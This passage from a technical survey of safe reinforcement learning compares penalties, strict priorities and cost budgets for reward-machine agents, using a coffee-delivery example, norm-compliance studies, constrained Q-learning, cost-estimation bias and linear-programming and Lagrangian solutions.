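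Skalse and colleagues prove that this converges to a lexicographically optimal policy in finite problems if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and τ is smaller than the smallest gap between the true values of two actions. A designer can't know that gap beforehand. The condition also can't literally hold when two actions tie, as "up" and pushing against the wall do here, so they presumably mean the smallest nonzero gap. They also prove a weaker result for any τ: in the limit, expected cost is at most τ/(1 − γ) above the minimum, which is 0.1 when τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. Neither result limits the cost the agent incurs while it is still learning.

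Giving safety strict priority has a practical advantage, because the designer doesn't need to know how much safety is attainable. There is always a policy that is as safe as possible, but no policy can meet a budget set below the lowest achievable cost.

It may not be a useful one, though. In one of their tests, an agent crossed a large grid with unsafe squares while the environment pushed it in a random direction on one step in ten. Their deep Q-network version was the safest of all the algorithms but earned no reward. Probably every route to the goal carried some risk, so an agent that puts avoiding risk first had no reason to set out. Two other versions of their method, which adjust the policy directly, were about as safe as the best of the constrained learners and earned more reward than any of them. In another test, a car had to get through a busy intersection. No algorithm collided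 noticeably less than an agent acting at random, but the priority learners still learned to reach their destination more often. Skalse and colleagues count this as failing gracefully, but that seems doubtful for a car, since an agent that can't learn to avoid collisions arguably shouldn't go on to learn to reach its destination.

In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) describe earlier priority methods as heuristics that have no guarantees and in some cases failed to reach the goal state.

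### Restraining bolts and norms

The most detailed work on penalties and priorities for history-dependent rules comes from research on norms, meaning the legal, social and ethical rules an agent should follow. This work starts with the restraining bolt, named after the *Star Wars* device that keeps droids obedient. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) defines a bolt as a set of temporal-logic formulas, each with a reward for satisfying it. An authority attaches the bolt to an agent that already has its own task and reward.

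The bolt can use features that the agent cannot observe. In one example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. It can detect where people and objects are, but not who is a minor or who has already had a drink. The bolt uses that information to update one automaton per formula, and passes only the automaton states and the extra rewards to the robot. In effect, the bolt is a reward machine whose labelling function is hidden from the agent.

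De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the agent can learn an optimal policy with ordinary reinforcement learning on its own state plus the automaton states. The proof assumes that, given these states, the hidden features don't help predict what happens next. This doesn't always hold. In their version of the video game Breakout, the agent sees the paddle and the ball but not the bricks, which affect where the ball goes. The agent still learned to clear the columns from left to right, as the bolt required. They leave open how large the bolt's rewards should be compared with the agent's own, which is the same problem as with the 0.171 threshold.

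Rewarding compliance causes a further problem, because an agent complies with a conditional rule whenever the condition is absent. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a plain-language account by the researchers, gives the example of a rule that cars must stop when pedestrians are at a crossing. A car rewarded for compliance earns the reward on every empty street, so it may learn to dawdle. The coffee agent has the same problem if it gets a bonus b for every step on which it doesn't carry coffee onto the carpet. If b is below about 0.067, it is too small to stop the agent crossing the carpet. If b is above about 0.111, the agent does best by standing still forever instead of delivering the coffee. Only the narrow range in between works, and some environments have no such range.

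Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, therefore made the bolt punish violations instead. Any punishment above 0.171 then works for the coffee agent, and standing still earns nothing. The bolt can also handle duties that arise only after a violation, such as slowing down to make room when the car behind is already too close. Each rule has its own formula and punishment, but a designer still had to find the size of each punishment by trial and error.

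### Computing the weights from a ranking

In 2025, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan solved that problem for small environments in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*. The designer ranks the norms, and an algorithm computes the punishments. Each norm becomes a separate objective with a value of −1 for each violation. After a violation, the norm's automaton resets so it can register the next one. The agent learns a Q-function for each norm and one for its task, and chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of Q-values.

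To compute the weights, a form of value iteration first finds the policies that are best for at least one choice of weights. A linear program then looks for the smallest weights that make the desired policy beat all the others by a small margin ε. For the coffee agent, the desired policy is the long route, so the weight r must satisfy 0.729 ≥ 0.9 − r + ε, and the smallest such weight is r = 0.171 + ε. A strict priority can thus be implemented as a fixed penalty if the penalty is large enough.

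Any policy that is optimal for the computed weights is guaranteed to respect the ranking. It minimises discounted violations of the top norm, then of the next norm among the policies that remain, and so on down to the task. If the norms never conflict, the agent minimises violations of all of them at once. This guarantee holds only for optimal policies, so it does not cover partly trained ones. Discounting also makes later violations count for less.

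Neufeld and colleagues tested the method in a simulation where a merchant gathers wood and ore to sell at a market, and some areas have bandits.

- **Conflicting norms.** The merchant had to reach the market before sunset and, as a lower priority, stay out of dangerous areas. The only way to the market led through one such area. With the danger norm alone, the merchant circled near home until time ran out. With both norms, it crossed the unavoidable area and went around a second one, although the dangerous path had more resources.
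- **A duty after a violation.** A merchant under attack in a dangerous area had to hand over its goods. It did so in the area it was forced to cross, and avoided the next.
- **A change of norms.** Taking wood was forbidden, but after 15 steps the merchant gained permission to take some if it had none. It left the first tree alone, took wood from the second, and then obeyed the ban again.

In the first case, reaching the market was the more important norm, but its weight was 15.5, compared with 57.5 for avoiding danger. This is probably because the merchant's ordinary reward for selling goods already drew it to the market. A reader therefore can't tell from the weights which norm ranks higher.

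The permission in the third case has a loophole that no weighting closes. A merchant could qualify for the permission again by dumping its wood. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) calls the gaming of norms "norm avoidance" and compares it to reward hacking.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. The number of candidate policies can reach the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. The coffee example has four actions and twelve pairs of square and machine state, so it could have up to about 17 million candidate policies. Finding the two weights in the first merchant case took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory.

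### Relaxing the ranking

In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (2026), Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler moved the method to neural networks and partly gave up strict priority. They object that under strict priority, a self-driving car whose top norm is to avoid collisions would never leave the garage, because every trip carries some risk.

One approach searches for the weights instead of computing them. An optimiser tries different punishments, trains agents with each, and scores the results by adding the task score to the compliance with each norm, with compliance for a norm of rank w multiplied by b^w. A very large b reproduces the strict ranking. With a small b, a big improvement on a minor norm can make up for a slight loss on a major one. This approach used b = 10.

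The test was a small Pac-Man maze, where eating a ghost earns 200 points. Without norms, agents trained with PPO, a common policy-learning algorithm, ate 3.6 ghosts per game. A "vegan" norm against eating ghosts reduced this to 0.005 and lowered their average score from 1,498 to 839. The researchers then added a conflicting, higher-ranked "hungry" norm, which required agents to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points. PPO agents broke the hungry norm in under 4% of games and ate about one ghost per game, close to the ideal. Agents trained with DQN broke it in 41% of games and won only 18%, so the right weights don't help if the learning algorithm can't find the policy that is best under them.

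In a variant that allowed blue ghosts, raising b improved compliance with the top norm only slightly and made compliance with the lower one much worse. That supports relaxing the ranking, but the designer then has to justify b, which is no easier to explain to an outsider than p. The search also took about 2,500 core-hours for one set of norms, since it used 100 trials of five policies each and a policy with 20 million training steps took about five hours on one processor core.

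### Safe distance inside a single reward

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, build safety into the reward of a reward machine. The machine has four states, one for each combination of keeping or changing lanes at a safe or unsafe distance. A distance is safe if the car could still avoid a collision when the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can. The reward is the car's speed divided by its desired speed in the safe states and 0 in the unsafe ones. For joining and leaving the highway, a collision also subtracts 320 from the reward. Episodes last at most 320 steps, so one collision roughly cancels the reward from a perfect episode.

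Current positions and the target lane determine this machine's state, so it stores no history, and an ordinary reward function could give the same rewards. Those rewards also set an implicit trade-off between safety and speed. A car following another at 6 metres per second when it could drive at 10 earns 0.6 per step. One unsafe step while overtaking loses 0.6, but each step at full speed afterwards gains 0.4, so two such steps more than make up for the loss.

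In simulation, the full system had no collisions in ordinary traffic on two lanes, several lanes or ramps. When other cars deliberately cut in, 92.9% of two-lane episodes were free of collisions, and the collision rate on several lanes was 13.4%. The reward machine contributed less to this safety than the component that applies a filter, which blocks actions the system judges unsafe. In the two-lane test with cars cutting in, removing the reward machine lowered the collision-free rate from 92.9% to 87.1%, while removing the filter component lowered it to 38.8%. Yan and colleagues also tested a learner that adjusts its penalty during training, as budget methods do, and its collision-free rate was only 37.9%. They don't mention a filter for that learner, so the result is weak evidence on whether one reward works better than a separate cost.

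The design sets no limit on the number of collisions or the time spent too close to other cars. With hostile drivers on several lanes, the average reward fell from 251 to 144, but it is impossible to tell from the reward alone how much of the drop came from slower driving and how much from crashes.

### What each choice suits

The three options respond differently when the building changes. Here the penalty is 0.2, the budget is 0.4, and all values count from the pick-up:

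| Floor plan | Penalty | Strict priority | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | never crosses | never crosses | crosses in 40% of runs |
| Detour two steps longer | always crosses | never crosses | crosses in 40% of runs |
| No way around the carpet | always crosses | never delivers | delivers in 40% of runs |

A fixed penalty works with any reinforcement learning algorithm because the agent receives a single reward. It is the right choice when cost has a real price in the same units as the reward, as electricity does for a delivery company. In that case, the agent should cross more often when the detour gets longer. A fixed penalty causes problems when the designer uses p in place of a limit that hasn't been specified.

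Strict priority suits duties that the agent must not trade for reward, as long as it can do its task without breaking them. If every useful action risks breaking a duty, the agent will do nothing useful.

A budget suits a risk that people can tolerate up to a point, and it stays meaningful when the floor plan or the reward changes. But an agent with a budget will use up all of it for even a tiny gain. If the detour were only slightly slower, the agent would still cross the carpet in 40% of runs, whereas an agent with a penalty would probably walk around it. The best policy may also have to randomise, and the learner has to adjust λ, the weight on cost, while it learns. Above all, someone has to justify the value of d.

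A designer can usually decide by asking:

- Would a large enough reward ever justify a violation? If not, use a strict priority. If even one violation in one run is unacceptable, the agent needs an every-run constraint, since a strict priority still works with averages.
- Can the agent do its job at zero cost? If it can't, a strict priority may leave the car in the garage.
- Does the cost have a price that people already accept? If so, use it as the penalty.
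- Who will defend d, and with what evidence? "The carpet can take ten spills a year" is a reason. "Training went well with 0.4" isn't.
- Will the rewards or the layout change later? A penalty that someone tuned for the old version may then permit what it used to prevent.
- Do all the costs need the same treatment? The machine can output several, so a delivery robot could pay a price for electricity, have a budget for carpet crossings, and put not bumping into people ahead of both.

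## Learning expected reward and expected cost in parallel

To stay within a cost budget, an agent has to predict the cost of its behaviour as well as the reward. It therefore learns two Q-functions from the same transitions. Q_r(s, u, a) estimates the expected discounted reward after taking action a in environment state s and machine state u, and Q_c(s, u, a) estimates the expected discounted cost.

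### One learning step

1. In environment state s and machine state u, the agent takes action a and observes s′. From the events L(s, a, s′), the machine outputs reward r and cost c and moves to u′.
2. The learner computes a temporal-difference target for each estimate, which combines the latest output with the current estimate for the next step:

 y_r = r + γ Σ_a′ π(a′ | s′, u′) Q_r(s′, u′, a′)

 y_c = c + γ Σ_a′ π(a′ | s′, u′) Q_c(s′, u′, a′)

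If u′ is terminal, the targets y_r and y_c are just r and c. The learner moves Q_r(s, u, a) a fraction α towards y_r, and Q_c(s, u, a) the same fraction towards y_c. It then adjusts the policy π using both estimates.

Take the coffee agent with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, and let every estimate start at 0. Its policy crosses the carpet in 40% of runs and goes around by the top row in the rest. The agent has just delivered a coffee by the short route, and the learner processes three stored transitions, starting with the last:

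| Transition | (r, c) | Target for Q_r | Target for Q_c | New Q_r | New Q_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet to office, in u₁ | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Coffee square to carpet, in u₁ | (0, 1) | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 | 0.225 | 0.5 |
| Top left to coffee square, in u₀ | (0, 0) | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.225 = 0.081 | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 0.0405 | 0.09 |

The 0.4 in the last row is the probability of crossing. The agent goes up with probability 0.6, but the estimates for going up are still 0. The update changes an entry for u₀ using entries for u₁, because picking up the coffee moved the reward machine from u₀ to u₁. The agent therefore learns, before it has any coffee, that fetching some will probably lead to a cost. With enough experience, the two values in the last row approach 0.718 and 0.36.

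### Why both estimates must evaluate the same policy

The targets above average over the actions of a single policy π. Ordinary Q-learning instead uses the highest Q_r in the next state. If the cost target similarly used the lowest Q_c, each estimate would be sensible by itself, but the two would describe different behaviour. In the third update, the reward target would be 0.9 × 0.225 = 0.2025, based on crossing, while the cost target would be 0, based on taking the detour.

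The mismatch doesn't disappear with more training. From the starting square, the two estimates converge to a reward of 0.729 and a cost of 0, which no policy can achieve:

| Behaviour from the start | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always cross the carpet | 0.729 | 0.81 |
| Always go around | 0.590 | 0 |
| What the mismatched estimates predict | 0.729 | 0 |

An agent that follows Q_r exceeds a budget of 0.5 by 0.31, but a designer would conclude that the agent was well under budget.

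Recent methods learn the reward and cost Q-functions for the same policy, so the two estimates describe the same behavior. *SGPC* (2026) defines both Q-functions as averages over runs of one policy. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) samples the next action from the current policy and uses it in both the reward and cost targets.

The stored transition may come from a different policy, since the condition only concerns what the target assumes will happen next. But Q_c then predicts the cost of π, which may differ from the cost the agent incurs while it explores. An agent that acts at random on one step in ten can exceed the budget throughout training even if π meets it. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) therefore limits how far an exploratory action may depart from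 the policy when the predicted cost would exceed the budget. Yang and colleagues let the learning policy act until the first cost occurs, then switch to a previously trained safe policy for the rest of the episode.

### Filtering actions by expected cost

An obvious rule is to take the action with the highest Q_r among those whose Q_c is within the budget. Suppose an agent passes two junctions in a row, with a budget of 0.5 and no discounting. Each junction offers a safe action with no cost and a more rewarding risky action with an expected cost of 0.4.

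| Q_c assumes that the agent later | Q_c of the first risk | Q_c of the second risk | Risks the agent takes | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acts as safely as possible | 0.4 | 0.4 | both | 0.8 |
| follows its actual policy | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 | 0.4 | second only | 0.4 |

In the first row, each risk passes the test because Q_c is calculated as if the agent will take no others. In the second row, Q_c at the first junction includes the expected cost of the risk the agent will take at the second. The first risk therefore fails the test, and the agent stays within the budget.

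However, it leaves 0.1 of the budget unused. Also taking the first risk in a quarter of runs would bring the expected cost to 0.5. The rule may also use the budget on the wrong risk. If the first risk gave a reward of 10 and the second gave 1, the agent would still take only the second. The best policy would always take the first and take the second in a quarter of runs, for an average reward of 10.25. Azpur's planned set of safe states, which depends on the learned cost, would have to avoid the same problem.

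The rule is also too strict because it applies the whole budget to each state separately. An agent that reaches a dangerous corridor in one run out of ten could accept an expected cost of 4 there and still average 0.4, but with a budget of 0.5 the rule would forbid every action there whose Q_c is above 0.5. If every action in a state exceeds the budget, the rule allows none of them, and the designer needs a fallback, such as taking the action with the lowest Q_c.

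Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, criticise turning a limit on whole runs into limits on single decisions. Such limits depend on estimates of future or past cost, which can make the agent too aggressive or too conservative. They instead add the exact cost so far to the state and subtract a penalty from the reward in runs whose total cost exceeds the limit. At the second junction, the agent knows whether the first risk did any harm. They prove that with a large enough penalty, the optimal policy for the penalised reward also meets the limit on average, though it may not be the best policy that does. A reward machine could store the running total in its state if costs are whole numbers and the limit is small, but the number of machine states would grow with the limit.

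### Constrained Q-learning

Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, apply the filter inside the learning target as well as when the agent acts. Their reward target is

y_r = r + γ max Q_r(s′, a′), taken over the actions a′ that the constraints allow in s′.

They show with a small example why filtering only at the moment of action isn't enough. An agent chooses between two paths. The upper path later forks into an unsafe branch worth 3 and a safe branch worth 1, while the lower path is safe and worth 2. Ordinary Q-learning values the upper path at 3, so the agent takes it. The filter then blocks the unsafe branch at the fork, so the agent gets only 1. If the Q-learning target also excludes the unsafe branch, the upper path is valued at 1 and the agent correctly takes the lower one. This is another case of the same-policy condition, since Q_r must account for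 how the filter will change what the agent does.

For limits that cover several steps, the algorithm estimates the undiscounted cost over the next H steps. The first estimate predicts the cost of one step. Each further estimate, for h steps, adds the observed cost to the estimate for h − 1 steps from the next state, assuming the agent takes the allowed action with the highest Q_r there. The cost estimates are therefore for the policy that the agent uses. A limit such as "at most two lane changes in ten seconds" can then be used directly in the algorithm.

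They tested the method in three settings:

- **Small decision trees.** The agent had to ignore between one and ten tempting but unsafe branches. Compared with Q-learning that gave an infinite penalty for unsafe states, the method needed 25% fewer samples with one branch and up to 90% fewer with ten.
- **Simulated motorway driving.** The agent could keep its lane or change to the left or right, and earned reward for driving close to its desired speed. It had to change lanes safely, keep right when there was room, and make at most two lane changes in ten seconds. All methods learned from the same 500,000 stored transitions, with ten training runs each and between 20 and 80 vehicles on the road. Only constrained Q-learning satisfied every constraint at every step, and it also drove fast. The agent that filtered only when acting never changed lanes at all.
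- **Recorded traffic.** The researchers extracted about 20,000 transitions from 147 hours of German motorway recordings. In simulation, an agent trained on these drove as well as one trained on simulated data with 20 to 40 vehicles, but there was a larger difference with 50 or more.

The driving results provide little evidence about how well a learned Q_c protects against accidents, because a hand-written planner decided which lane changes were safe and the agent learned a cost estimate only for comfort. The method that the paper calls Lagrangian is also a weak baseline, because it used fixed penalty weights chosen by a random search over 50 settings. A real Lagrangian method adjusts its weights during training.

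Kalweit and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the method finds the best deterministic policy when only actions with no predicted violations are allowed. The proof doesn't cover a positive budget, under which the method can miss the best policy. At the two junctions, with rewards of 10 and 1, the best deterministic policy takes only the first risk, while the filter leads the agent to take only the second.

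*Safe Wasserstein Constrained Deep Q-Learning* (2020) uses a similar reward target and learns a separate function for each constraint. It updates these functions before Q_r so that the reward target uses the latest set of allowed actions. It also tightens each limit by a safety margin. The safety guarantees start only after the first update, and the agent acts essentially at random during the first episode.

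### Discounted estimates and per-episode budgets

Because Q_c discounts late costs, the learner can't compare it directly with a per-episode budget. With γ = 0.99, an accident at step 200 counts as only about 0.13, so a policy that crashes at that step in every run would meet a budget of 0.2 on discounted cost, even if the designer meant to allow only one crash in five runs.

A cost budget has no effect if it exceeds the largest possible discounted cost, which *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* gives as c_max/(1 − γ), where c_max is the highest cost of a single step. If c_max is 1 and γ is 0.99, this maximum is 100. A limit of 150 unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode, if applied to the discounted cost, would therefore allow every policy, including one that is unsafe at every step.

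*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) offers a conversion. If an episode has N steps, the designer tolerates an average of f costs of 1 per step, and costs are equally likely at every step, the matching discounted budget is

d = f (1 − γ^N) / (1 − γ)

For long episodes, this is close to f/(1 − γ), so allowing one unsafe step in ten (f = 0.1) with γ = 0.99 gives d ≈ 10.

The assumption that costs are spread evenly matters because, when they aren't, the limit d can accept a policy with too many accidents or reject one with few enough. Suppose an episode has 200 steps and the designer accepts 0.2 accidents per episode. Then f is 0.001 and d is about 0.087. A policy that crashes on the last step of 60% of runs has three times as many accidents as the designer accepts, but its discounted cost is only about 0.08, so it meets the limit. If a policy instead crashes on the first step of 10% of runs, it has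 half the accepted number of accidents, but its discounted cost of 0.1 exceeds the limit. History-dependent costs are often uneven like this. The coffee agent, for example, can't incur any cost until it has fetched the coffee.

Cost can have its own discount factor, as in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), without breaking the same-policy condition, because both estimates still assume the same actions. In episodes of limited length, the cost can go undiscounted, as in Jiang and colleagues' formulation, which discounts only the reward. The cost estimate must then account for the number of steps remaining, since an agent with 5 steps left usually faces less cost than one in the same place with 500 left.

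It also matters which states the learner averages over before comparing Q_c with d. The budget applies from the start of a run, so the correct quantity is

J_c(π) = Σ_s μ(s) Σ_a π(a | s, u₀) Q_c(s, u₀, a)

where μ is the distribution of starting states. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead average Q_c over a batch of stored transitions from all stages of a run. On the coffee agent's short route, Q_c is 0.81 at the start, then 0.9, 1 and finally 0 on the carpet, since no further cost follows. The average is about 0.68, so a budget of 0.7 would seem to be met when it isn't.

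### Errors in the cost estimate

Neural networks that replace the tables take the machine state as an additional input. Wu and colleagues train separate networks for reward and cost, while Kalweit and colleagues use one network with several outputs to speed up training. A shared network saves computation, but a frequent reward signal may shape its internal features more than a rare cost does. Separate networks avoid this risk and allow a different learning rate for each estimate.

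Rare costs are hard to estimate with either design. If crossing a certain floor causes an accident once in a thousand crossings, an agent that has crossed it 500 times has a 61% chance of having seen no accident. Its data then give no reason to estimate the cost above 0.

Even when costs are common, the learner tends to estimate them too low, because it looks for policies with a low Q_c and so favours actions whose cost it has underestimated. Suppose two actions both have a true expected cost of 0.5, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. The lower estimate is 0.45 on average. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate is almost always 0.4. The learning targets then pass the error back to earlier states. Evaluating the agent's own policy doesn't prevent this, because the learner chose that policy using the same faulty estimates.

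Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, compared the cost estimated by two established algorithms with the average cost over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. Both algorithms consistently and significantly underestimated the cost.

Errors in Q_c do more harm than errors in Q_r, according to both Wu and colleagues and *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025). If every reward estimate is 10 too high, the best action still ranks first. But the learner compares the cost estimate with a fixed limit, so a small underestimate can make a violation look like compliance. This argument slightly understates the harm from errors in Q_r, because once the agent weighs reward against cost, the size of the differences in Q_r matters as well as their order.

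Researchers have tried several ways of making the cost estimate more cautious.

**Several cost networks.** Wu and colleagues train four or six cost networks from different starting weights and estimate the cost as the mean of their outputs plus k standard deviations. If three networks give 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the mean is 0.4, but with k = 2 the estimate is 0.56, which would exceed a budget of 0.5. In their tests on simulated robots, k = 0 led to many more violations, and on two tasks the agent never learned to meet the limit. Too large a k reduced the reward. The method also placed bids for 47,244 advertisers on a real advertising platform over four weeks, where it had to meet each advertiser's target return. In the fourth week it missed the target in 17.26% of cases, which is still high but lower than the next best method's 19.50%. The approach relies on the networks' estimates differing where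 data are scarce. If the training data include no accidents, all the estimates may be near 0.

Gao and colleagues keep a memory of states in which the agent recently incurred a cost, and add an extra cost to the learning target when the current state resembles them. The extra cost shrinks when the cost estimate turns out too high. They tested this on eight simulated robot tasks, with six runs per method and ten million steps per run. The method greatly reduced violations, with rewards similar to those of the other methods. Adding a fixed amount to the cost worked less well, and adding 5 caused more violations than adding 3, so raising every estimate equally is not a reliable way to reduce violations.

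Li and colleagues predict the full distribution of total costs instead of only the average. In some tasks they discard the lowest predictions to offset underestimation. In navigation tasks with rare costs, the error in their estimates shrank towards zero during training, while competing methods were unstable or too cautious. Early in training, however, the estimates were still too low, and the agent exceeded its cost limit. They conclude that when costs are rare, underestimation is a bigger obstacle than how the agent explores.

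The experiments also covered driving in dense simulated traffic, with 2,000 test runs per scenario. The table shows how many runs had a collision. The basic method combines soft actor-critic, a common off-policy algorithm, with an adjustable penalty on cost.

| Scenario | Basic method | Wu and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 194 | 186 | 99 |
| Intersection | 33 | 23 | 12 |
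| T-junction | 55 | 36 | 21 |

Each method had only one training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. A fourth method, which used the same kind of cost estimate but explored differently, had 97, 18 and 28 collisions. This suggests that much of the improvement came from the cost estimate. But that method was often too cautious and ran out of time in 887 of the overtaking runs.

None of the methods came close to meeting the cost limit of 0.01. Colliding or leaving the road incurred a cost of 10, so the limit allowed about one such event in a thousand runs, ignoring discounting. At the intersection, the agent trained by Li and colleagues had 14 in 2,000 runs, about seven times as many as the limit allowed.

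**Caution about unfamiliar actions.** Errors in estimated cost are a worse problem when an agent learns only from stored data, because it can't try an action to find out that the estimate was wrong. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) therefore raises the average estimated cost of unsafe actions, and of actions unlike those in the data, to at least a chosen threshold. *Don't Trade Off Safety* uses several networks in the same way as Wu and colleagues, and acknowledges that this leaves fewer policies the agent can choose from. The agent may then reject a good policy only because the data contains too few examples of it.

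## Keeping expected cost within the budget

If the building's manager accepts carpet crossings in 40% of deliveries, the coffee agent has a budget of d = 0.4, with cost counted from the pick-up. An agent that knows the transition probabilities can compute the best policy for this budget exactly. An agent that must learn from experience usually subtracts a weighted cost from its reward and adjusts the weight until its behaviour meets the budget. The weight may then cycle, with each policy either over budget or too cautious.

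### An exact solution for a known model

The occupancy measure of a policy records how often the agent takes each action in each pair of environment state and machine state, with later visits discounted:

x(s, u, a) = Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, u_t = u, a_t = a)

The expected return and cost are then plain weighted sums:

J_r(π) = Σ x(s, u, a) r′(⟨s, u⟩, a)

J_c(π) = Σ x(s, u, a) c′(⟨s, u⟩, a)

Action probabilities don't have this property. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 by turning right at two junctions in a row, any left turn ends the run, and there is no discounting. One policy always turns right and earns 1, and another always turns left and earns 0. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that turns right half the time at each junction, which earns 0.25 on average. Averaging their occupancy measures gives a policy that turns right half the time at the first junction and always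 at the second, because only the first policy reaches the second junction. This policy earns 0.5 on average, halfway between the original two.

The best policy therefore comes from a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. For the product CMDP it reads:

maximise Σ x(s, u, a) r′(⟨s, u⟩, a)

subject to Σ x(s, u, a) c′(⟨s, u⟩, a) ≤ d

Σ_a x(s′, u′, a) = μ′(⟨s′, u′⟩) + γ Σ_{s,u,a} p′(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) x(s, u, a) for every pair ⟨s′, u′⟩

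x(s, u, a) ≥ 0

The equations in the middle are flow constraints. They require the discounted visits to each pair to equal the visits from runs that start there plus those from runs that arrive there.

Many authors multiply x by 1 − γ so that it sums to 1. Return and cost then need a factor of 1/(1 − γ). *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) includes this factor, but Kushwaha and colleagues leave it out of their linear program. With γ = 0.9, the program as printed would allow a cost of 10d, so if d = 0.4, the coffee agent could cross the carpet every time.

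On the coffee square, with coffee in hand, the agent has two sensible choices. Let x_R be the value for stepping right onto the carpet and x_U the value for going up. Runs start here, so x_R + x_U = 1. The two routes have returns of 0.9 and 0.729, so the expected return is

0.9 x_R + 0.729 x_U = 0.729 + 0.171 x_R

and the cost is x_R. The return grows with x_R, so the best choice is the largest value that the budget allows, x_R = 0.4:

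| Position in u₁ | Action | x | Contribution to return | Contribution to cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee square | right, onto the carpet | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Carpet | right, into the office | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Coffee square | up | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Top left | right | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Top middle | right | 0.486 | 0 | 0 |
| Top right | down, into the office | 0.4374 | 0.4374 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.7974 | 0.4 |

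To recover the policy, the agent divides each value by the total for its pair:

π(a | s, u) = x(s, u, a) / Σ_a′ x(s, u, a′)

On the coffee square this gives 0.4/1, so the agent takes the short route with probability 0.4. The division changes the result if the designer discounts from the start of the episode, because the coffee square's total is then only 0.81. The budget still limits x_R to 0.4, so the agent takes the short route with probability 0.4/0.81, or about 0.49. If a pair's total is 0, the agent never reaches that pair, so the policy can assign it any action.

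The same division explains Altman's result that the agent needs no memory beyond the machine state. The occupancy measure of any policy, even one that depends on the whole history of the run, satisfies the flow constraints, and dividing gives a policy that depends only on ⟨s, u⟩. When γ is below 1, the flow constraints have exactly one solution for fixed action probabilities, so the two policies have the same occupancy measure and therefore the same expected return and cost. The spread of costs from run to run may differ.

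The agent needs to randomize, but only a little, since the best deterministic policy within the budget always takes the long route. If the agent can reach n pairs, the program has an optimal solution with at most n + 1 positive values of x, one for each flow constraint and one for the budget. Every reachable pair needs at least one positive value, so the agent has to mix two actions in at most one pair. With m budgets, it has to mix actions in at most m pairs.

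The coffee example has 12 pairs and four actions, so its program has 48 unknowns. The program for the grid of 100 squares with 1,024 machine states would have about 410,000. A learner could estimate the transition probabilities and solve the program with those estimates, but *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai, 2024) points out that storing them takes too much memory when there are many states.

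### Learning with a price on cost

The Lagrangian method does without the model. It combines return and cost in one expression,

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

where the Lagrange multiplier λ is the price of a unit of cost. Maximising over policies the lowest value that L takes over all λ gives back the constrained problem. If a policy is over budget, a high enough λ makes L as low as one likes. If it is within the budget, L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the return.

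The method reverses the order. For each λ it finds the policy that maximises L, and then it looks for the λ that makes this maximum as small as possible:

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of L(π, λ)

The inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with reward r − λc, as with a fixed penalty. A solution to both the inner and outer problems is a saddle point of L, where the policy maximizes L given λ and λ minimizes L given the policy.

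If the coffee agent crosses with probability q, then L = 0.729 + 0.171q − λ(q − 0.4). The best q is 1 when λ is below 0.171 and 0 when λ is above it, so the inner maximum is

0.9 − 0.6λ for λ ≤ 0.171

0.729 + 0.4λ for λ ≥ 0.171

The lowest point is at λ = 0.171, where both lines give 0.7974, the same value as the linear program. The duality gap, which is the difference between the answers to the reversed and original problems, is therefore zero here. The optimal λ is also the rate at which the best return rises with the budget, so each extra 0.1 of budget adds 0.0171 until the agent crosses every time.

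Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero whenever rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy is strictly within the budget (Slater's condition). Their proof averages occupancy measures. For the best policies under any two budgets, there is a single policy whose occupancy measure is the average of theirs, so it achieves their average return at their average cost. The best return for a budget halfway between the two is therefore at least the average of the two best returns. This makes the curve of best return against budget concave, which together with Slater's condition rules out a gap. For the coffee agent, the curve is 0.729 + 0.171d up to d = 1 and stays at 0.9 for larger budgets.

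Slater's condition also limits how high the price can go. If some policy π† has a cost below d, then

λ∗ ≤ (J_r(π∗) − J_r(π†)) / (d − J_c(π†))

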